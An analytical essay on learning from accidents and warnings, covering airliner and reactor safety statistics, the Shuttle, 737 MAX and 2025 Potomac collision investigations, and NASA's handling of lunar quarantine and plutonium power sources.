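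Downer gives this as the reason airliners have rounded windows. The lesson spread quickly from De Havilland, the Comet's British manufacturer, to its American competitors. The designers of the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8 added fail-safe features, and the two aircraft took most of the market.

Later lessons were more obscure. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight, and a crew member was swept out and killed. Cracks had grown around the rivets because of metal fatigue, manufacturing flaws, and years of short flights in salty, humid air. *Anatomy of a disaster* proposes the term "epistemic accident" for failures like this, which happen because a reasonable belief was wrong in a way that only an accident would reveal. Whether Aloha fits is debatable, since Boeing had already warned airlines about the joints and the airline's inspectors had missed cracks.

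The FAA can encourage this way of working but can't enforce it completely. It can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but no rule can fully define "light". Downer argues that people inside the manufacturers have to care about the difference, and must sometimes give up an attractive innovation without numbers to justify the decision. Manufacturers, like airlines, also have a commercial motive for safety. Downer thinks Boeing has lost some of this culture. His evidence includes the 737 MAX crashes and the January 2024 Alaska Airlines flight on which a panel covering an unused exit blew out. Workers had failed to put back the bolts that held it in place, a mistake that ordinary inspection should catch.

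According to Downer's account, the FAA therefore deserves less credit than its paperwork suggests. Regulators helped preserve the habits that made airliners reliable, but the companies had much of the knowledge and motive.

### How new is too new?

Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi have also studied Boeing's 787, the first large airliner with a mostly composite structure. They found that many aviation engineers considered the move to composites radical. If those engineers are right, manufacturers can make a radical change and still produce a reliable aircraft. Boeing's table shows no 787 destroyed in an accident by the end of 2025, although its counting rules exclude the Air India 787 that crashed that June.

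Downer answers in a note that engineers' opinions are not the right measure of novelty, and he thinks their calling the 787 radical shows how conservative the industry is. This is a fair point about engineers, but it could make his theory circular. If innovations count as incremental when they work and radical when they fail, no aircraft could show that he is wrong. He can avoid this with a test that doesn't depend on the outcome, and his remark about military use comes close to one. Composites had flown on military aircraft for decades before the 787, so by that test the material was not new, even if building most of an airliner from it was.

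### Concorde

Concorde is Downer's main example of an airliner that abandoned the proven design. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as other airliners. That speed required a triangular wing, heat-resistant alloys, and a nose that drooped so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed after takeoff from Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. France's accident investigators, the BEA, reported the next month that a tire had burst on the runway, probably after running over a piece of metal, and that this had damaged the aircraft's structure and systems less than a minute and a half before the crash.

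Concorde had only one fatal crash in 27 years, but it made few flights for an airliner. Downer puts its total at about 50,000, compared with 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period. Both figures look wrong. Boeing gives Concorde a rate of 11.36 losses per million flights, which with one loss implies about 88,000 flights, and AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft* gives about 80,000. For the 737, *Accident Rates By Aircraft* gives 76 million flights by the end of 2004, while Boeing's rates imply somewhat more than 100 million by the end of 2003. Downer's 232 million can't be right, because it would be more than half of the 430 million flights that Boeing counts for all airliners since 1959.

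Even after the corrections, Concorde's loss rate was still about 8.5 times that of the oldest 737s and about 30 times that of the 737s built in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Boeing's figures.

One crash proves little about how safe an airliner is. Concorde would have had about a 3% chance of at least one loss in 88,000 flights if it had been as safe as the later 737s, and about an 11% chance if it had been as safe as the oldest 737s. Until the crash, its loss rate was zero, and a table of accident rates would have ranked it among the safest airliners in the world. Downer's point about small numbers therefore applies to his own best example. Concorde was probably much less safe than ordinary jets, but the statistics are too weak to convince someone who doubts it.

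The cause of the crash is better evidence that a new design brings new dangers. Concorde's wing gave little lift at low speed, so it needed very fast takeoffs, which put unusual strain on tires that were close to large fuel tanks. But this danger was known before the crash in 2000. In June 1979 tires burst on a Concorde leaving Washington, and the debris punctured its fuel tanks. The manufacturers and regulators made some changes, but not enough. So the accident was partly a failure to learn from a near miss, which could also happen with a conventional aircraft.

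### Why reactors are harder

Downer wrote his paper partly to answer people who think nuclear power can follow aviation's path. He describes a manager at an expert forum who predicted that the kind of engineering that made flying safe would also make reactors safe and lead the public to trust them. The comparison has some appeal because both technologies are complicated and about seventy years old, and each has its own federal regulator. Like the aviation regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses designs that nobody has used yet by combining test results with calculations about redundancy.

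But the world had only about 400 working reactors in 2011, and by then all reactors together had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, or 127 million hours. That is roughly a fifteenth of the hours the jets have flown. Downer says it is about a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require.

How far operating experience falls short depends on the safety requirement. The NRC's goal is for a reactor's core to suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. If all reactors had been alike, 14,500 reactor-years would have been enough to notice a large departure from that goal, though not to confirm that the industry had met it. For a new design such as Westinghouse's AP1000, whose makers claim less than one such accident in a million reactor-years, there is far too little experience to check the claim.

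Reactors are also much less alike than airliners. They differ in their cooling, their generation, and the changes builders make to protect against local floods and earthquakes. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that little could be learned from those reactors about the safety of others. Downer observes that if an accident at a different kind of reactor doesn't count as evidence, neither do that reactor's years without an accident.

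### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The best-known prediction came from the US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, often called WASH-1400, which estimated about one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. Downer cites two estimates of the actual rate. M. V. Ramana puts it at one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, and Behnam Taebi and colleagues put it at between one per 1,300 and one per 3,600. By these estimates, meltdowns have been roughly six times as frequent as the study predicted, or more.

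Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, but they can be counted as one accident because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Together with Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, that makes three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years. If the prediction had been right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents by then. This seems to count against the prediction, although the study's estimate was for American reactors, which did not include Chernobyl's design.

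Using only American experience makes the comparison fairer but leaves too little data for it to be of much use. Large US power reactors have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years and had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If the true rate were one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years. If it were one per 3,000, there would be about a 60% chance of no more than one. The American record is compatible with both rates, so even after half a century of operation we can't tell whether the 1975 estimate was about right or several times too low. This supports Downer's argument better than the worldwide figures do, because his main claim is that nobody can know the true rate.

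### The regulators' side

Regulators argued about this among themselves long before Downer did. *Safe Enough?* (2021), by the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock, covers seven decades of attempts to quantify the risk of a reactor accident, both to regulate reactors and to persuade the public that they were safe. In 1978 a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

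The accident supported the study in one respect. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, while the study had found that small leaks and operator mistakes were more likely to lead to a meltdown. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling water. The study had identified the right kind of weakness, even if its estimate of the total risk was unreliable, and this is the best argument for continuing to calculate the risk of reactor accidents.

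The nuclear industry can also learn from smaller failures. Pumps, valves and backup generators fail often enough to produce useful statistics, and after Three Mile Island American operators set up an institute to share their experience. Downer grants that the industry learns some general lessons, such as not putting all of a plant's backup generators underground, but argues that aviation's lessons are much more numerous and specific.

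Governments could also choose to make reactors more alike. France built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts to closely related designs, and no country has come closer to standardizing reactors the way airliners are standardized. But 34 reactors operating for forty years provide only 1,360 reactor-years of experience. Standard designs also bring back the common-cause problem, because one fault can affect a whole fleet. When inspectors found cracks in the pipes of several French reactors in 2021 and 2022, the operator had to shut others to check for the same fault, and nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in about thirty years. Airlines face the same problem when a regulator grounds a model, but they usually have other models to fly.

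### What another technology would need

Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, extends the argument to deep-sea drilling and the systems behind nuclear deterrence. He concludes that understanding why jetliners don't crash should make people doubt claims that other technologies never fail. He argues that making a fundamentally different design as reliable as a jetliner means starting almost from the beginning.

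An industry that starts from the beginning will have accidents. The jet industry learned from hundreds of fatal ones, and after each, the rest of the fleet, the manufacturers and the investigators could carry on. The same method can work for a technology that exists in many similar copies, changes slowly, and fails in ways that society can survive. Medical devices and elevators may meet these conditions. If a single failure could be a catastrophe, engineers would have to learn almost everything from near misses and tests, and Downer argues that tests miss the failures that matter most.

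For reactors, he recommends that governments study the effects of a meltdown and plan for one, unless somebody can establish that it is too unlikely to worry about. He complains that evacuation plans assume small leaks, and that operators put several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the others. He blames the 1975 study for ending official interest in the consequences of a disaster. That is too harsh, because the study estimated deaths as well as probabilities, and after Three Mile Island the NRC required evacuation planning for about ten miles around each plant. But at Fukushima the Japanese government ordered people to leave an area extending more than twelve miles from the plant, and the American government advised its citizens to stay fifty miles away.

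## What accident investigations found: the Space Shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX and the 2025 Washington collision

Official accident investigations are good evidence of whether US agencies act on near misses and other warnings before anyone dies. Investigators can demand internal documents and question witnesses, so they usually find out who knew about a danger beforehand and what those people did about it.

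### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, where a pair of rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. NASA had known about the weakness for years. Engineers found a damaged O-ring after the Shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and more damage after later flights. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in a memo that the problem could kill people.

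The forecast for the night before the launch was well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's booster managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers and approved the launch.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, described estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Feynman pointed out that at management's rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

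The Shuttle's full record settles this disagreement. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions. The chance of losing two or more was about 39% if the risk on each mission was 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

Feynman also criticized NASA's reasoning for continuing to fly. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way to the point of failure, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. He compared the O-ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The beam should not have cracked at all, so the bridge has no safety factor.

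In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". A part behaves in a way its designers didn't expect. Engineers study the problem, decide the risk is acceptable, and fly again. When the flight goes well, they come to see that amount of damage as normal and pay attention only to something worse. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking a crew's lives.

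Thiokol's engineers had themselves accepted the erosion on flight after flight, so Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch better than the more popular story that managers under schedule pressure ignored good engineers. Her account fits the night before the launch less well. The engineers objected that night, and the managers in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA would normally have demanded proof that it was safe.

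Seventeen years later NASA lost Columbia in a similar way. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and hit the left wing. The damaged wing failed during re-entry on February 1, killing another seven astronauts. The Shuttle's original specifications did not allow any debris from the tank to hit it, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions for which NASA had usable pictures. Managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them.

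The board that investigated the Columbia accident concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. It found that schedule pressure had returned and that engineers again had to prove that something was dangerous. The Rogers Commission had called for an independent safety office, but in 2003 the Shuttle's safety staff still depended on the Shuttle program for funding. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* reports that outside experts warned NASA in 1985 and again in 1999 that the Shuttle was still experimental, but the board found that NASA kept treating it as an ordinary operational vehicle.

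Vaughan worked for the Columbia board and helped write its comparison of the two accidents, so the board's use of her theory doesn't independently support it. But the evidence that NASA had accepted foam strikes much as it had accepted eroded O-rings doesn't depend on her theory.

NASA fixed the joint, and the redesigned boosters worked on all 110 missions after Challenger, including Columbia's last. But within seventeen years, the agency had forgotten what it learned about how to treat warnings.

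### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep maneuvers. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down needlessly, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

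This happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. It happened again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing another 157.

The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part may fail, which should have ruled out relying on one sensor. But the requirement is stricter for failures with worse consequences. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within about four seconds. That rating made a single sensor acceptable. Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email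 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, and made the system work at low speeds. Some of the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft did not know about these changes.

Boeing's own employees did a lot of the checking. The law lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, and since 2009 Boeing had run a unit whose members acted for the agency. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit, which had about 1,500. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a survey that year, 39% of respondents who did this work at Boeing said they saw signs of undue pressure.

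There is a reasonable case for delegation, since the FAA could hardly hire enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and airliners became very safe under earlier versions of it. But delegation depends on the company telling the regulator what it knows. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn about the MAX. Airline pilots' manuals left out MCAS, so the Lion Air crew had no way of knowing that it was the system pushing the plane's nose down.

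Boeing's secrecy does not excuse the FAA's decisions after the first crash. Nine days after it, the agency ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a tail stabilizer that moves on its own. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, because it believed that pilots who had read the reminder could handle the malfunction in the meantime. The second crash came 132 days after the first. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

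This is the worst evidence against the FAA in any of these cases, because the agency had an estimate of how many crashes to expect. Its officials may have reasoned that most of those crashes were decades away, and that a software fix within months would prevent nearly all of them. That reasoning was sensible if pilots would respond as Boeing had assumed, but the Lion Air crash had just given the FAA a strong reason to doubt that they would.

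### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it inside a manufacturer, and the company may not interfere with their work. Before the agency delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. Their employees gained protection for reporting safety problems.

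The law barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner after December 2022 unless the aircraft had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. When two further versions of the MAX were about to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them in return for some other safety improvements.

The blowout of a panel on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024 was a partial test of the reform. Nobody died, although people might have if the aircraft had been higher and passengers had been walking around. The NTSB found in 2025 that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticized the FAA for failing to catch repeated problems with the way Boeing recorded the removal of parts.

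The law mainly covered the approval of designs, and this was a mistake in a factory, so it doesn't show that the law's new rules failed. But the FAA still wasn't watching Boeing closely enough. Its administrator, Michael Whitaker, told the Senate in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off. The FAA did react much faster than in 2018, grounding 171 similar aircraft the next day and soon stopping Boeing from increasing production of the MAX.

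### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on a training flight, while a regional jet from Wichita was about to land at Reagan National Airport. They collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's route, Route 4, had been drawn by the FAA to pass beneath the jet's approach to runway 33.

Helicopters on that part of the route were supposed to stay below 200 feet. The NTSB (2025) found that a helicopter at that height might pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. But both the Army and the FAA allow pilots to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude, and permitted altimeter errors can total more than another 100 feet. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, sets out its full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Of 523 helicopter flights on that stretch in the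 year before the collision, 260 exceeded the height limit at some point.

Several smaller things went wrong that night. The helicopter crew's altitude reading was probably about 100 feet too low, so they thought they were under the limit. Interference blocked the word "circling" when the controller told them where the jet was going. Later, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of an instruction to pass behind the jet. The instructor pilot twice told the controller that he could see the jet, but he was probably looking at another one. The controller had up to 12 aircraft on his frequency because the tower had combined his job with the helicopter controller's, even though it had enough staff to keep the two jobs separate.

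The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA first in its statement of probable cause. It cites the agency's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. It also cites the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The statement then names the helicopter crew, the tower and the Army.

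The FAA had plenty of warning. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings and had 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial airplanes and helicopters, or one for every 62 takeoffs or landings, according to Michigan Public (2025). The definition includes aircraft as much as a nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically, so most of these events were not alarming. But in 85 cases the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Pilots also filed reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, coincidentally also 85.

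After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, near the site of the 2025 collision, a group of FAA controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They made more proposals in later years, and Homendy reports that members of the group could not recall senior managers explaining why they had not adopted the proposals. The FAA also refused to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart, arguing in part that "hotspots" are for aircraft moving on the ground. Its rules required it to review the chart every year, but it could not produce a record of any review.

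The FAA's software for finding this kind of risk generated 874 reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, because they were mostly checking whether anybody had broken a rule. This may be the clearest example of normalization since the Shuttle. Controllers called their way of coping with too much traffic "make it work", and because it kept working, managers had little reason to stop it.

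The Army knew less because it did little to look for hazards. It had no program to review recorded flight data from its helicopters, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

The FAA does not require ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the aircraft around them and might have helped the jet's crew. It picks up the positions that most aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast through a system called ADS-B Out. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not add requirements for ADS-B. The NTSB's simulations suggest that a system using ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the impact. Their existing equipment gave them 19 seconds.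 The system works best when every aircraft is broadcasting its position, and the helicopter was not broadcasting through ADS-B Out.

WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as admitting that "the data was there" but nobody had analyzed it effectively. This is true of the close-proximity counts, but it understates the FAA's failure, because controllers had reached the right conclusion without those counts.

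### What has happened since

The FAA closed the dangerous section of Route 4 within seven weeks, which the NTSB said went further than it had asked. In May 2025, after another Black Hawk caused airliners to abandon their landings, the FAA suspended military helicopter training near the airport, according to AVweb's *Army Looks to Resume Helicopter Training Near Reagan National*. The FAA also cut the limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026. Relying on pilots' eyesight to keep helicopters and airplanes apart was one of the main causes of the collision, and by May 2026 the FAA had stopped letting controllers do so near congested airports, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

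Progress on the rest is slower. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In September 2026 it rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*. The Army's investigation found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). A National Academies review in November 2026 found that some of the weaknesses remained.

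Congress has been arguing mainly about ADS-B In. A Senate bill to require it by the end of 2031 fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House in March 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'armée américaine accepte de reporter la reprise des vols d'hélicoptères*. Homendy says the NTSB has sought the requirement for more than 20 years. Leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees agreed on the requirement in principle on November 17, 2026, but had not settled the rules for military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. In December the Army dropped a plan to resume training flights near the airport that month, and an official said it hoped to resume them in January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

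### Who was judging the risk

In all three cases, the organization that wanted the activity to continue also judged whether it was safe. NASA decided whether to launch its own Shuttles. Boeing employees approved much of Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. At Reagan National, the FAA drew the helicopter route, ran the tower and was responsible for reviewing both. In 2004 it had created an internal office to oversee air traffic, but the office did not get the route moved.

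Outside investigators did much better work, but mostly after people had died. The Rogers Commission, the Columbia board, the House investigators and the NTSB all found the important facts within about two years. The NTSB had also pressed for ADS-B In long before the collision, but it can only make recommendations. Aviation safety is usually described as a system in which an independent investigator watches a regulator and the regulator watches a company. That is accurate about what happens after a crash, but it poorly describes what happened before these accidents.

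The warnings were quite different. Engineers objected to the Challenger launch the night before. The FAA had a forecast of future MAX crashes, and at Reagan National it had thousands of small events and some unwelcome proposals from its staff. Better data would have helped the Army, but probably not NASA or the FAA, whose people had already identified the danger. Those two agencies needed someone with the authority to stop the activity and a reason to use it.

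### Does learning from deaths count as success?

Defenders of the system can accept nearly all of this, since they think learning from failures is what made flying safe. The redesigned booster joint is evidence for their view, and so is MCAS, which now compares both sensors and can act only once each time they show a dangerous angle. Each disaster also killed far fewer people than the changes that followed it may save over decades of flying.

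Critics reply that this works only if society can survive the first accident, a point that follows from Downer's account. NASA could stop flying Shuttles for 32 months after Challenger, and US airlines could do without the MAX for 20 months, while engineers fixed the problems.

The critics have the better argument on these cases. A government trying to prevent a catastrophe would have to act on warnings like the eroded O-rings, the forecast of 15 crashes and the 85 very close passes, and in each case the agency waited. Defenders could say that agencies often act on near misses. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew landing at San Francisco mistook a taxiway for the runway and descended to about 60 feet over waiting airliners before climbing away. No one was injured, but the FAA soon banned visual approaches to that airport at night whenever the neighboring runway was closed.

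Hamaad Raza, whose wife died on the flight from Wichita, used to reassure her that flying was safe, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. He said he had "blind trust" in American aviation because of its track record, and he now thinks the crash was inevitable. The national record was as good as he believed, but it was an average over millions of flights and therefore a poor measure of the risk from one badly placed helicopter route.

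### What the reports leave out

Investigations start from accidents, so they can't show how often an agency heeds its warnings. Measuring that would require recording warnings as they arrive and tracking what follows each one, including the many that come to nothing. Researchers estimate that 81–87% of the conflict alerts in control towers and centers are nuisance alerts, and the Washington tower had five separate alerts in the last 18 minutes before the collision. Hundreds of Shuttle parts had the same top criticality rating as the booster joint, so if NASA had stopped flying whenever anyone worried about one of them, it would hardly have flown at all.

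Hindsight makes this worse, because investigators know which memo to look for. But it doesn't excuse the FAA at Reagan National. None of the 85 very close passes counted there by December 2024 had ended in a collision, but that record is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to about 3.5% per pass. At about two such passes a month, that would mean a collision roughly every year. The true risk was probably much lower, but the FAA had no good evidence that it was low enough.

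Looking only at failures also misled the people deciding whether to launch Challenger. They compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern, because damage had occurred on both cold and warm days. The Rogers Commission included the flights without damage and found that damage had occurred on all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F or warmer.

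## How aerospace agencies handled their own rare, extreme risks

American aerospace agencies have sometimes dealt with dangers that could harm far more people than an airliner crash. NASA brought rocks back from the Moon before anyone knew for certain that it was lifeless. The Navy and NASA launched plutonium on rockets that sometimes failed. NASA is responsible for finding asteroids that might hit the Earth, and satellite operators have left so much debris in some orbits that those orbits could eventually become unusable. These cases test how the agencies handle rare, extreme risks more directly than airline accidents do, because nobody could learn the odds by counting past disasters.

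### Apollo and lunar microbes

If the Moon had microorganisms, astronauts might carry them to Earth, where people, crops or sea life might have no resistance to them. In 1964 a conference of scientists and federal officials concluded that nobody could rule this out. It recommended a strict quarantine of at least three weeks for returning astronauts, according to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*.

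Most scientists thought lunar life very unlikely. In 1969, Time's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?* quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan as saying that Apollo 11 was perhaps 99% sure not to bring back organisms, but that the other 1% was too much to be complacent about. The 1% covered any organism, so the chance of a harmful one was lower. The worst case had no obvious limit. John Rummel, a former planetary protection officer at NASA, says in Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* that if the crew had brought back organisms able to reproduce in the ocean, "we would have been toast".

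The chemist Edward Anders thought the danger was negligible. He argued that meteor strikes had been knocking pieces of the Moon onto the Earth for billions of years, so life here had already been exposed to any organisms they carried. He and several colleagues offered to swallow lunar samples to prove it. Sagan doubted that organisms could survive the heat of such an impact. Scientists identified the first lunar meteorite in the early 1980s, confirming that Anders was right about the rocks, but none was known in 1969.

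NASA originally planned to lift the sealed capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the crew still inside. The astronauts would then move into a modified Airstream trailer, kept at low pressure so that air would leak in rather than out. They would travel in it to Houston and stay in the new Lunar Receiving Laboratory while biologists exposed plants and animals to lunar dust.

The plan began to fail years before the flight. In October 1966 NASA learned that no American carrier had a crane that could safely lift the capsule and crew in high seas, so the astronauts would have to open the hatch in the Pacific. Another problem emerged in April 1968: the capsule would vent its air into the atmosphere at 10,000 feet. Engineers considered a filter for the vent but rejected it because it would weigh 30 pounds. The astronauts were supposed to vacuum up the dust on the way home, but the vacuum cleaner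 didn't work very well. The astronauts wore isolation suits from the capsule to the ship and found seawater inside when they took them off, so the suits may have leaked.

Inspectors found 82 problems at the laboratory in October 1968, and a review that December found about 140, according to CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms* (2023). Gloves cracked, and sterilizers filled with water. After a last rehearsal in June 1969, technical staff thought the laboratory was no closer to ready than it had been in March, but its temporary director certified it. Lunar material from Apollo 11 got past the barriers and exposed 24 workers, who had to go into quarantine. During the Apollo 12 quarantine, a cut glove exposed 11 more, and some of their colleagues left the area before the guards arrived.

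The environmental historian Dagomar Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, used archives to show that officials knew the containment was inadequate. They privately agreed that if the Moon had microbes, the Apollo missions would release them on Earth, while NASA publicly said it could protect the planet. The scientists at the 1964 conference had expected quarantine only to slow the microbes while researchers looked for a countermeasure. Degroot says NASA largely hid the failures of containment. That seems right for the laboratory but less so for the splashdown, because *Time* reported the gap in containment there before the launch.

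### Who could have stopped Apollo 11

Several people had the power to object. A 1963 memorandum from President Kennedy's White House required agencies to get the President's approval for large experiments that might damage the environment (Pugel 2017, *Restricted by Whom*). In 1965, the Public Health Service told NASA that it would not let the astronauts into the United States unless NASA took more care than it had with earlier crews.

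An interagency committee led by David Sencer, who ran what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also oversaw the quarantine. Accounts of its power differ. Pugel says NASA regarded it as advisory, and six of its eleven members came from NASA. Apollo Explorer's copy of an official history, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, says the committee could impose its requirements but gave way at least as much as the engineers did. In April 1969 Sencer wrote to NASA's administrator that opening the hatch at sea violated the idea of containment, but he then agreed to it. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) suggests he may not have wanted to be remembered as the man who kept the country from reaching the Moon on time.

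No plague followed the Apollo quarantine, but that is almost no evidence that the quarantine worked. Suppose someone in 1969 thought the quarantine was equally likely to be airtight or useless, and gave a 1% chance that the crew would bring back something harmful. The chance of no outbreak was then 100% if the quarantine was airtight and 99% if it was useless. Seeing no outbreak should have raised that person's confidence in an airtight quarantine from 50% to 50.3%.

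It is fairer to judge NASA by what it knew at the time. According to NASA's own history, the agency consistently protected three astronauts from a fairly likely injury instead of protecting the world from a very unlikely infection. This had some justification at splashdown, because lifting the capsule in rough seas could have killed the crew. Leaving out the 30-pound filter is harder to defend, because NASA rejected it for its weight with about 15 months left to make room for it, and assuring the public that the quarantine would work is harder to defend than either. Officials accepted the risk on other people's behalf, mainly because they feared that the Soviet Union would reach the Moon first, and the people who might have been harmed had no chance to object.

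### Plutonium power sources

Some spacecraft can't rely on solar panels, so they get electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium-238. This kind of plutonium won't explode in an accident, but inhaling fine particles of it raises the risk of cancer.

In April 1964 a Navy navigation satellite failed to reach orbit and burned up with about a kilogram of plutonium on board. Its designers had planned for this. Day explains in *Nuclear Transit* that the satellite had fins to help it burn up on re-entry and vaporize the plutonium, so that the material would spread too thinly to give anyone a large dose. By 1970 researchers could find traces of it in soil on every inhabited continent. Nobody has traced a death to it, but a few extra cancers would be impossible to pick out among the millions that occur anyway.

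The government then tried to contain the fuel instead. Martin Marietta, which built the next generator, the SNAP-19, designed one heat source to disperse its fuel and another to re-enter intact. Idaho National Laboratory's *Atomic Power in Space* (2026) lists larger amounts of fuel as one reason for the change. The first generators in orbit carried 1,800 curies (a measure of radioactivity) of plutonium, while those on the Apollo missions carried about 25 times as much. The next successful mission with a plutonium generator flew five years after the accident.

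Two failed missions soon tested the new approach. In May 1968 a rocket carrying a weather satellite strayed off course, and a safety officer blew it up, dropping two SNAP-19s into the sea off California, as The Space Review's *Lost and found on the Pacific floor* recounts. Searchers recovered them that autumn with the fuel intact. Two years later Apollo 13's lunar module brought its plutonium back into the atmosphere, and the fuel container apparently reached the bottom of the Pacific without leaking. The agencies had learned from the earlier release even though it harmed nobody they could identify, as critics of aviation's reliance on accidents would want, but they still needed that release to prompt them.

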